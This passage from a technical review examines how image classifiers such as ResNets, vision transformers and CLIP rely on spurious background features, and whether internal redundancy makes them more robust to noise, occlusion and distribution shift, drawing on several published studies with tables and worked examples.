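The denominator includes errors made on clean images. These errors are unrelated to noise, and they lower the score most for models that lose little accuracy to noise.

Suppose two classifiers use only the object, and both are 90% accurate on clean pictures. Noise around the object doesn't change the accuracy of either. Noise on the object lowers the first classifier's accuracy by 40 points and the second's by 4. Their RCS values are 40/(40 + 20), or 67%, and 4/(4 + 20), or 17%. By this score, the second classifier seems to rely far more on spurious features, although neither uses them.

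Leaving out the term 2E means measuring the largest possible gap from the model's clean accuracy instead of from 100%. The last column of the table shows the result, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Clean | Noise around the object | Noise on the object | RCS | Score without clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 89.5% | 88.2% | 67.6% | 46.7% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 46.4% | 63% |
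| Swin-T | 92.2% | 91.5% | 86.3% | 23.1% | 78% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 21.9% | 57% |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 26.8% | 54% |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.6% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 18.4% | 44% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 28.3% | 49% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 12.2% | 38% |

When clean errors are excluded, Swin-T scores higher than ResNet-50, and DeiT-B/16 comes within 6 points of ResNet-50. Much of the apparent difference between transformers and convolutional networks therefore depends on how the score is scaled. The result for CLIP depends less on scaling, since its ViT-B/32 still has the lowest score in the table.

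The new column has a weakness too. Several networks were more accurate with noise around the object than on the clean pictures. EfficientNet-B4, for example, rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. This may be because the noise hid a distracting background, or because the clean accuracies aren't exactly comparable with the others. An error of even a point or two would greatly change the scores of models like Swin-T, which lost only 0.7 points to noise around the object.

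Noise around the object lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 by 12.9 points and its ViT-B/32 by 7.7, while noise on the object lowered it by 37.5 and 17.3 points, respectively. The ViT tolerated noise better in both places but had the lower RCS, like the ViT trained on ImageNet. Both encoders learned from the same images, so architecture probably affects how well an encoder tolerates noise, although the two encoders also differ in size.

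### Where the divide between the families disappears

Even by RCS, the divide almost vanishes in networks that learned without labels. With the DINO training method, a ResNet-50 scored 34.3% and two small ViTs scored 33.1% and 34.4%. With the MoCo-v3 method, a ResNet-50 scored 28.2% and two ViTs scored 28.8% and 33.9%. Each network had a final linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

On average, training without labels lowered the RCS of ResNets by 15 points and raised that of transformers by 10. Because this change in training method closed the gap, architecture alone probably doesn't explain why transformers relied on spurious features.

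Singla and colleagues offer two conjectures. The first is that transformers lack a suitable built-in bias, such as a convolution's focus on neighbouring positions. The second is that the heavy augmentation used to train DeiT, Swin and similar networks often damages the object in the picture, which could lead a network to rely on the surroundings instead. The second conjecture would help explain why the architecture families differ less when they share a training method that also relies on augmentation.

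Patch size is one design choice that seems to matter. In the original ViTs, patches 32 pixels wide gave a lower RCS than patches 16 pixels wide, in both the base model (18.4% against 26.8%) and the small model (19.7% against 31.2%). Larger patches may mix more of the object with its surroundings before the first layer.

The smallest ViT, ViT-T/16, had an RCS of 51.7%, higher than ResNet-50's. Yet noise around the object lowered its accuracy by 24.3 points, the largest such drop among all 42 models. Its RCS was high only because noise on the object lowered its accuracy even more, to 11.7%.

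### Hand-drawn outlines and stronger noise

Moayeri and colleagues, whose formula Singla and colleagues adapted, had tested fewer models but with better masks. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 pictures from 20 ImageNet classes, merged into ten classes such as "truck", "ship" and "frog". People outlined the object in each picture and attributes such as wheels, horns and floppy ears, so the masks don't depend on what a ResNet-50 detects. The researchers froze each model and trained only a new linear classifier for the ten classes.

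The experiment used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255 of the brightness range. ResNets' scores stayed about the same across these levels. Transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets when the noise was weak, but their scores rose with stronger noise. The noise level in Salient ImageNet, 0.25, is about 64/255, near the weak end of this range. Singla and colleagues may therefore have tested transformers at a level where they look unusually dependent on the surroundings.

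The formula alone could produce this rise, although Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt by attending less to a region as it becomes more corrupted. For example, a model with a 2% error rate on clean pictures might always lose four times as much accuracy to noise on the object as to noise around it. If weak noise lowers its accuracy by 2 points and 0.5 points, its score is 1.5/(2.5 + 4), or 23%. If strong noise lowers its accuracy by 24 points and 6 points, its score is 18/(30 + 4), or 53%. ResNets lose more accuracy even to weak noise, so clean errors would affect their scores less.

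A test without noise provides some separate support for the transformers. When Moayeri and colleagues painted the background grey, transformers remained accurate, while adversarially trained ResNets and a ResNet trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, lost the most accuracy. The researchers then trained new linear classifiers on these pictures, and only the transformers' features allowed high accuracy. Removing the background therefore seems to have disturbed what transformers encoded about the object less than what ResNets encoded.

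Moayeri and colleagues also removed single attributes by painting them grey. For most combinations of model and attribute, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point. CLIP's ResNets lost the most, about 3.5 points on average. A simple classifier given only a list of the attributes reached 93.3% accuracy, so the attributes carry useful information, but the models evidently had other ways to recognise the objects. The losses might be larger among ImageNet's thousand classes, because this test used only ten quite different ones, and a truck without its wheels still looks more like a truck than a frog. Moayeri and colleagues did not test EfficientNet.

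Training also affected the scores in this study. CLIP and SimCLR lowered them, and DeiTs scored well below ViTs despite having the same architecture. In Salient ImageNet, DeiT-B/16 also has a lower RCS than ViT-B/16, but the order reverses when errors on clean images are excluded, so the contrast between DeiT and ViT may depend partly on how the score treats these errors.

### The same pictures without added noise

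Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later criticized noise tests in *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), arguing that accuracy losses from noise can't reasonably be compared across very different models. Some models, especially vision transformers, are trained with noisy images as augmentation, so noise disturbs them less, whatever features they rely on.

Wang and colleagues altered the masked regions in three other ways: they removed the colour, blurred the fine detail, or cut the region into small squares and rotated each one at random. They did this for all 5,000 pairs of a class and a neural feature. For spurious features, they left out any part of the mask that overlapped the object. They tested a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, which are similar in size and were both trained only on ImageNet.

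The accuracy losses of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S had a correlation of 0.724. A feature that affected one model's accuracy usually affected the other's, even though ResNet-50 uses convolutions and DeiT-S uses attention. The losses were least alike for rotated squares, which often barely affected DeiT-S but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy. The correlation doesn't show which model lost more overall, because it would be perfect even if DeiT-S had lost exactly half as much as ResNet-50 on every feature.

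For a larger comparison, Wang and colleagues used unaltered photographs. They ranked the images of each class by how strongly they contained its spurious features:

spuriosity = average of (rᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ over the class's spurious neural features

where rᵢ is the detector's activation for the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. An otter in water ranks high and an otter on land ranks low. For each of 357 classes, they compared a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked validation images. These images were new to the models, unlike the training images in the noise tests.

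Each of the 89 models was on average 10 to 30% less accurate when the spurious features were missing. The variance of this gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. The per-class gaps of a typical pair of models had a correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data matters far more than how it learns.

That conclusion supports the training view, at least for training data, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because every model was tested on the same 20 pictures per class. If three of the ten low-ranked otter pictures are blurry or show a half-hidden animal, most models will misclassify them, and their gaps for otters will agree for reasons unrelated to water. Testing the models on different pictures of each class would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared pictures.

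CLIP did much better here than in the noise test. Wang and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on low-ranked pictures from its accuracy on high-ranked ones, and zero-shot CLIP models were further above this line than any other kind of model. The paper's introduction calls CLIP the most biased, but the detailed results contradict this. CLIP is therefore the most dependent on surroundings as measured by RCS, but among the least dependent when the surroundings are naturally absent.

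CLIP may have this advantage because it never learned associations specific to ImageNet, such as otters with water. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a linear classifier on ImageNet labels on top of the same CLIP encoder. Part of a model's dependence on a spurious feature therefore comes from its class weights rather than its encoder. Under the score-margin hypothesis, zero-shot weights might make CLIP's answers easier to disturb, but they also seem to protect it from ImageNet's associations. CLIP may still rely on other spurious features from its own training data, which a detector trained on ImageNet would miss.

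In 15.7% of the classes, models did better when the spurious feature was missing. The most extreme case was "car wheel", where accuracy was 54 points lower on the pictures that showed the most of the car, presumably because models tended to name the car instead. This makes it more plausible that noise around an object actually helped some networks in the RCS test.

### Retraining a ResNet

None of these studies compares a ViT with a ResNet trained using up-to-date methods. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison, but it suppresses one type of information across the whole picture instead of hiding one pattern such as water.

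The study suppressed shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the object's overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. It suppressed texture by smoothing the picture with a filter that keeps edges fairly sharp, and colour by converting the picture to greyscale. People and models were tested on 800 pictures in 16 broad classes. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and each model kept.

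| Tested | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

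When local shape was suppressed, ResNet-50 with basic training kept 36 percentage points less of its accuracy than the ViT. With modern training (stronger augmentation and regularisation, and a longer schedule), the difference was less than 2 points. The architecture was the same, so about 95% of the original gap came from training. Retraining also removed the gap for overall shape and closed about half of the gaps for texture and colour.

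This is strong evidence for the training view, but the modern training recipe may have prepared the network for this test. Burgert and colleagues point out that some augmentations resemble their alterations. Cutout, for example, hides a square of the picture during training, which is a little like shuffling squares. The retrained ResNet-50 may therefore tolerate damaged pictures better while still depending just as much on local shape in ordinary ones. Noise tests on transformers have the same problem.

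EfficientNet is an exception, keeping only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, less than the basic ResNet-50. In Singla and colleagues' tests, however, EfficientNets tolerated noise much better than ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues take EfficientNet's drop in accuracy as a sign that better training is not always enough and that architecture or limited capacity may still play a part.

Their scoring may have made EfficientNet look worse, because an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right class a probability above 50%. EfficientNet did so for only 86% of the unaltered pictures, compared with 95% for the basic ResNet-50. When the researchers used the most probable class instead, the result without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the basic ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, a newer version of ConvNeXt. They did not report this figure for EfficientNet.

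Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. The networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Many of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour, and those trained on aerial or satellite images lost much more accuracy than the others when texture was suppressed. All the networks had the same architecture and basic training recipe, so these differences came from the images and the tasks.

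## Whether redundancy makes a classifier more robust

Researchers often call a network robust if it keeps its accuracy after losing many units. But a classifier can run into at least four kinds of trouble, and withstanding one does not guarantee withstanding the others:

- Internal damage: some of the network's units are missing or have wrong values.
- Noise and occlusion: grain or blur spoils the picture, or something covers part of it.
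- Adversarial changes: an attacker alters the pixels slightly, in whatever way is most likely to cause an error.
- Distribution shift: the pictures differ in kind from the training pictures, such as sketches, or ducks on land.

Two papers that report "robustness" may have measured different things, because the boundaries between categories of robustness are not fixed. For example, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, counts poor image quality as a form of distribution shift but treats noisy images as a separate category.

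### Ten copies of one cue

Suppose a classifier has ten units that all output 1 when the picture contains water and 0 otherwise. Its "duck" score is the sum of these outputs, and its "hen" score is always 0.5. A second classifier also has ten units, but only one detects water. The other nine each detect a different part of a duck, such as the bill or the webbed feet. Its "duck" score is also the sum of its units' outputs, but its "hen" score is always 5.5, so it answers "duck" only when at least six units detect their cues.

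| Test | "Duck" score and answer, ten copies of water | "Duck" score and answer, ten different cues |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on water, all units present | 10, duck | 10, duck |
| Duck on water, nine units removed | 1, duck | 1, hen |
| Duck on land, all units present | 0, hen | 9, duck |

The first classifier still works after losing any nine units, but it fails on every duck on land. The second recognises ducks on land but fails once it has lost five units. Copies of one cue therefore help a classifier withstand the loss of units, while having different cues helps it when one cue is missing from the image. Lowering the second classifier's "hen" score to 0.5 would let it withstand nine losses too, but it would then misclassify a hen beside a pond as a duck.

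Copies help less against noise in the picture than against noise inside the network. If each of *n* copies has an error of typical size s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten copies of a feature make independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error to 32% of s, the value for a single copy. But grain in a photograph affects all ten copies, and if it gives their errors a correlation of 0.9, averaging only reduces the standard deviation to 95% of s. Copies also don't protect against an attacker, because a change to the pixels that stops one copy from detecting the water stops all of them.

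The correlation between ducks and water is spurious. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that spurious correlations were much harder for models than the other shifts it tested, even when several of those were combined. Redundant units for a spurious feature can be a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues improved a ViT's recognition of freight cars and similar classes by removing a misleading direction, which would have been harder if the model had several scattered copies of it.

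### Hiding parts of the picture

The best-known evidence that vision transformers are robust comes from covering parts of the image. Naseer and colleagues divided each ImageNet picture into 196 patches, blacked out a random selection of them, and averaged the results over five runs. With half of the patches black, DeiT-S classified 70% of the pictures correctly. ResNet-50, which has about the same number of weights, classified only 0.1% correctly, which is chance level. With 90% of the patches black, the larger DeiT-B still reached 37%.

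The features before the final layer changed much less in the transformers. With a quarter of the picture hidden, DeiT-B's final class token had a correlation of 0.90 with its value on the intact picture, compared with 0.32 for ResNet-50's features.

Removing features and hiding parts of the picture rank the networks differently. When Naseer and colleagues zeroed half of the features at one point inside each network, DeiT-B lost far more accuracy than ResNet-50 did at its fourth stage. But with half of the picture hidden, DeiT-B still scored about 75%, far above ResNet-50. The two tests agree only when features are removed at the start of the network, where ResNet-50 also collapsed after losing a quarter of them. Black patches disturb the earliest layers too, so ResNet-50's poor results in both tests may come from the same sensitivity to early damage.

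The black squares probably cause much of ResNet-50's failure by adding sharp edges that ordinary photographs don't have. A lack of information can't explain the failure, because DeiT-S recognised most of the same pictures.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with newer networks and two sizes of black square. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures, which must have been fairly easy, because most of the intact networks classified over 96% of them correctly.

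| Network | Intact | 10% hidden, 16-pixel squares | 50% hidden, 16-pixel squares | 50% hidden, 8-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 75.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2% | 96.5% | 70.1% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 88.8% | 58.1% |
| ViT-B | 97.5% | 96.9% | 89.2% | 40.0% |
| Swin-T | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.1% | 85.4% |
| Swin-B | 97.6% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

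ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, but with 16-pixel squares it did almost as well as ViT-B. So the difference between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S does not hold for convolution and attention in general. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports a similar result for RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large filters. RepLKNet withstood hidden patches about as well as a ViT, and better when nearly the whole picture was hidden.

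The size of the squares matters because a ViT cuts the picture into 16-pixel patches. If the black squares line up with these patches, hiding half of the picture leaves about 98 of the 196 patches fully visible. With 8-pixel squares, each patch contains four squares and has a 1 in 16 chance that all four are visible, so only about 12 patches remain fully visible. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 89% to 40%, although the same share of the picture was visible. Naseer and colleagues found that ViT-L's accuracy also dropped when they shifted the black squares off its patch grid. Their other transformers still did better than ResNet-50 after the shift, and even when single pixels were blacked out, so alignment explains only part of the transformers' advantage.

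Training probably explains another part of the difference. The usual training recipes for DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt include random erasing, which overwrites a rectangle of the image, while the basic ResNet-50 recipe does not.

Newer studies support both explanations. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), CLIP models with transformer encoders withstood scattered occlusion much better than those with convolutional encoders, though both were about equally accurate on uncovered vehicles. But two of the transformers had the same architecture and differed in robustness, which the paper attributes mainly to stronger augmentation and better data. *CODI* (2026) made ViTs more tolerant of hidden patches by changing only their training, and the improvement grew as more of the image was hidden.

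One comparison across studies suggests a link between tolerating the loss of units and tolerating occlusion. With half of the picture hidden by 16-pixel squares, Swin beat ConvNeXt by 21 points at the tiny size, 18 at the small size and 4 at the base size. When Berisha and colleagues removed about half of the MLP neurons from networks of the same designs, Swin retained more accuracy, by 48, 44 and 7 points. Both gaps were much smaller at the base size. But the comparison covers only three pairs of networks, and ConvNeXt did better than Swin when Malik, Shamshad and colleagues removed more and more pixels from one side of the picture to the other.

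### Many parts together, or several small sets

Occlusion tests measure how much of a picture a network can lose, but not how it uses what remains. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, examined this on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They divided each picture into 49 squares, blurred most of them, and searched for the smallest sets of visible squares that gave a network at least 90% of its confidence on the full picture. They then removed squares from each set and counted the subsets that still gave at least half of that confidence.

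| Network | Sufficient sets per picture | Squares per set | Smaller subsets that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, one modern recipe | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call Swin, ConvNeXt and the undistilled DeiT compositional, because these networks add up evidence from many parts of the picture. If five parts of a duck each supply a fifth of the confidence, hiding one leaves 80% of it. They call the older convolutional networks and the distilled transformers disjunctive. Such a network might be confident when the head and the bill are visible, or when a wing and a foot are. Hiding the head then does not lower its confidence, because the wing and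 the foot are still visible, but hiding both the head and the wing leaves neither pair complete.

Larger sets automatically have more subsets, with 62 for a set of six squares and 254 for a set of eight. This inflates Swin's count, but it can't explain ConvNeXt's, which is 18 times as high as ResNet-50's even though ConvNeXt's sets are smaller. The other half of the description, that older networks rely on many alternatives, fits less well. ResNet-50 with basic training had fewer alternative sets than any standard transformer in the study, so this reliance is more typical of retrained ResNets and distilled transformers.

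Part of the difference comes from normalisation. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T that used smaller regions of the picture, then replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The number of subsets fell by 78% in both models, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, and they suggest that this lets a few channels with large activations dominate. Their measurements of ConvNeXt's last block are consistent with this. Distillation also affects the count, lowering it by 81% in DeiT-S without changing the architecture.

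A compositional network has overlapping evidence, so each lost part of the picture weakens the answer a little, while a disjunctive network has backup sets of parts, so losses do no harm until every set is missing a part. In both networks, the redundant parts may all show the same cue. A compositional network might add up eight squares of water and fail when the duck is on land, just as the first duck classifier does. Neither pattern shows how many units carry the evidence, because a head-and-bill set and a wing-and-foot set could both affect the answer through the same "duck" unit.

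Jiang and colleagues did not test which pattern is more robust. They suspect that relying on a few local features makes a network easier to attack, but that a disjunctive network may stay more consistently confident when something covers the object. Their ConvNeXt versions differ only in normalisation, so they would be good for testing whether these patterns are linked to the effects of internal damage. If removing a few of the strongest channels also reduced accuracy more in the batch-normalised version, the dominance of those channels would explain both results.

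Different cues are easier to find across networks than within one. Jiang and colleagues used one network to pick out the important regions of a picture and showed only those regions to another. Networks of the same family responded more alike than networks of different families. Averaging the predictions of a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ResNet-50 gave 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three alone. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that adversarial changes designed for a ViT rarely fooled a ResNet, and that changes designed for a ResNet rarely fooled a ViT.

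### When robustness and tolerance of damage diverge

More training data can make a classifier less redundant but more robust. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that their ViTs tolerated the loss of blocks less well after more pre-training. They also tested the same families of models on ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather and digital distortions), ImageNet-R (paintings, embroidery and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified). ViTs trained only on ImageNet did worse than ResNets of similar size on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. After pre-training on 300 million images, ViTs did better than ResNets on all three datasets, though ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets by design.

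The ViTs with the most pre-training were the most robust to altered pictures, but they did not best tolerate the loss of blocks. This is good evidence against a general rule that tolerance of internal damage produces robustness, with two reservations. First, pre-training also made the ViTs more accurate on ordinary pictures, and accuracy on ordinary pictures largely predicted accuracy on altered ones. Second, losing blocks is only one kind of damage. By the measure in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, redundancy in the final features of ViTs rose with pre-training, as robustness did.

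The same paper contains the clearest association between redundancy and resistance to attack. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, a random tenth of the final features was over 90% similar to the full set, on a measure of how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. That network also needed far fewer features than the standard one to classify new kinds of images. But adversarial training is designed to make a network resist attacks, and the redundancy may be a by-product of that training. A network that can no longer use fragile patterns has fewer patterns to store and more room for copies of the rest.

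A network can also be more robust to shifts without being more resistant to attack. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with the same recipe. The transformer's advantage against adversarial attacks disappeared, but it remained more accurate on corrupted and stylised pictures. Architecture therefore seems to affect robustness to shifts, although training recipes matter there too. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which gradually changes pictures, for instance towards a cartoon style, ConvNeXt was more robust than a baseline ViT of similar size. It was less robust than DeiT3, a ViT trained with a modern recipe, although it was more accurate than DeiT3 on ordinary pictures.

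### Spare weights that corrupted pictures need

A part of a network that seems redundant on ordinary pictures may be necessary for harder ones. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) pruned networks in steps, retraining after each step. They recorded the largest share of each network they could remove before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point, separately for ordinary and corrupted test pictures. The ResNet-18 in the table was trained on ImageNet and the other two networks on CIFAR-10.

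| Network | Weights, ordinary | Weights, corrupted | Filters, ordinary | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WideResNet-16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |

VGG-16 and the WideResNet look equally redundant on ordinary pictures. On corrupted pictures, almost as many of the WideResNet's weights could still be removed, but far fewer of VGG-16's could. For some kinds of noise, almost none of a ResNet-20's weights could be removed.

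These results support a limited link between redundancy and robustness, because some of the apparently spare weights helped with corrupted pictures. But the networks had been retrained, unlike in ablation. The gap also shrank when Liebenwein and colleagues added some of the corruptions to the training pictures, so a pruned network can recover part of its robustness if its designers know which corruptions to expect.

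### Testing both on the same models

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, came closest to a direct test. They compared CLIP encoders with encoders of the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels, using ImageNet and five shifted datasets, including sketches and photographs of objects in unusual positions. To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, they used a measure called effective robustness:

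effective robustness = A_shift − σ(0.76 × ln(A/(1 − A)) − 1.49)

Here A is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, A_shift is its average accuracy on the shifted datasets, and σ is the sigmoid function. The second term is the shifted accuracy that earlier ImageNet models with the same A would typically reach. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Encoder and training | ImageNet | Shifted datasets | Expected | Effective robustness |
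|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 points |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 75% | 35% | 34% | 1 point |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 80% | 41% | 39% | 2 points |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 68% | 60% | 29% | 31 points |

Training affected robustness much more than architecture did, and the training data seem to matter more than the captions. Versions of CLIP trained on captioned ImageNet pictures had no effective robustness.

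Crabbé and colleagues then split each classifier's final weights into separate directions and removed them one by one, starting with those the classifier used least. Removing about 80% of the directions had little effect on accuracy in both robust and non-robust models. Effective robustness also hardly changed in the zero-shot CLIP models, so the spare directions did not make CLIP robust. Past 80%, the models trained on ImageNet labels lost accuracy faster than CLIP.

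Removing these directions differs from removing units in two ways. Each direction mixes many units, and removing the least-used directions first shows how much of the final layer the classifier barely uses. It doesn't show whether several units carry the same cue. CLIP could also look unusually fragile in an ordinary ablation. Crabbé and colleagues found that many of the robust encoders, including ResNets, had a few final activations far larger than the rest, while the non-robust ones had none. As with other massive activations, setting one of these to zero might do far more damage than fixing it at its mean.

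No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed individual units from a set of classifiers and also measured the same classifiers' accuracy under distribution shift, so the correlation between the two is untested. One result is a reason for caution about predicting that correlation from internal measurements alone. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) measured how far a network's responses to the background cancelled one another out. Under heavy blur they cancelled more strongly, but the remaining response grew by 59%.

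Researchers could test directly whether redundancy improves robustness by training several dozen versions of one ResNet and one ViT with varied recipes, then comparing the accuracy each version loses when random units are removed with its effective robustness. To count distinct cues rather than copies of the same cue, they could remove all the units or directions that respond to water together, then do the same for bills and for feet. If the duck example is a good guide, the number of distinct cues a network can use should predict its accuracy on ducks on land better than the number of random units it can lose.
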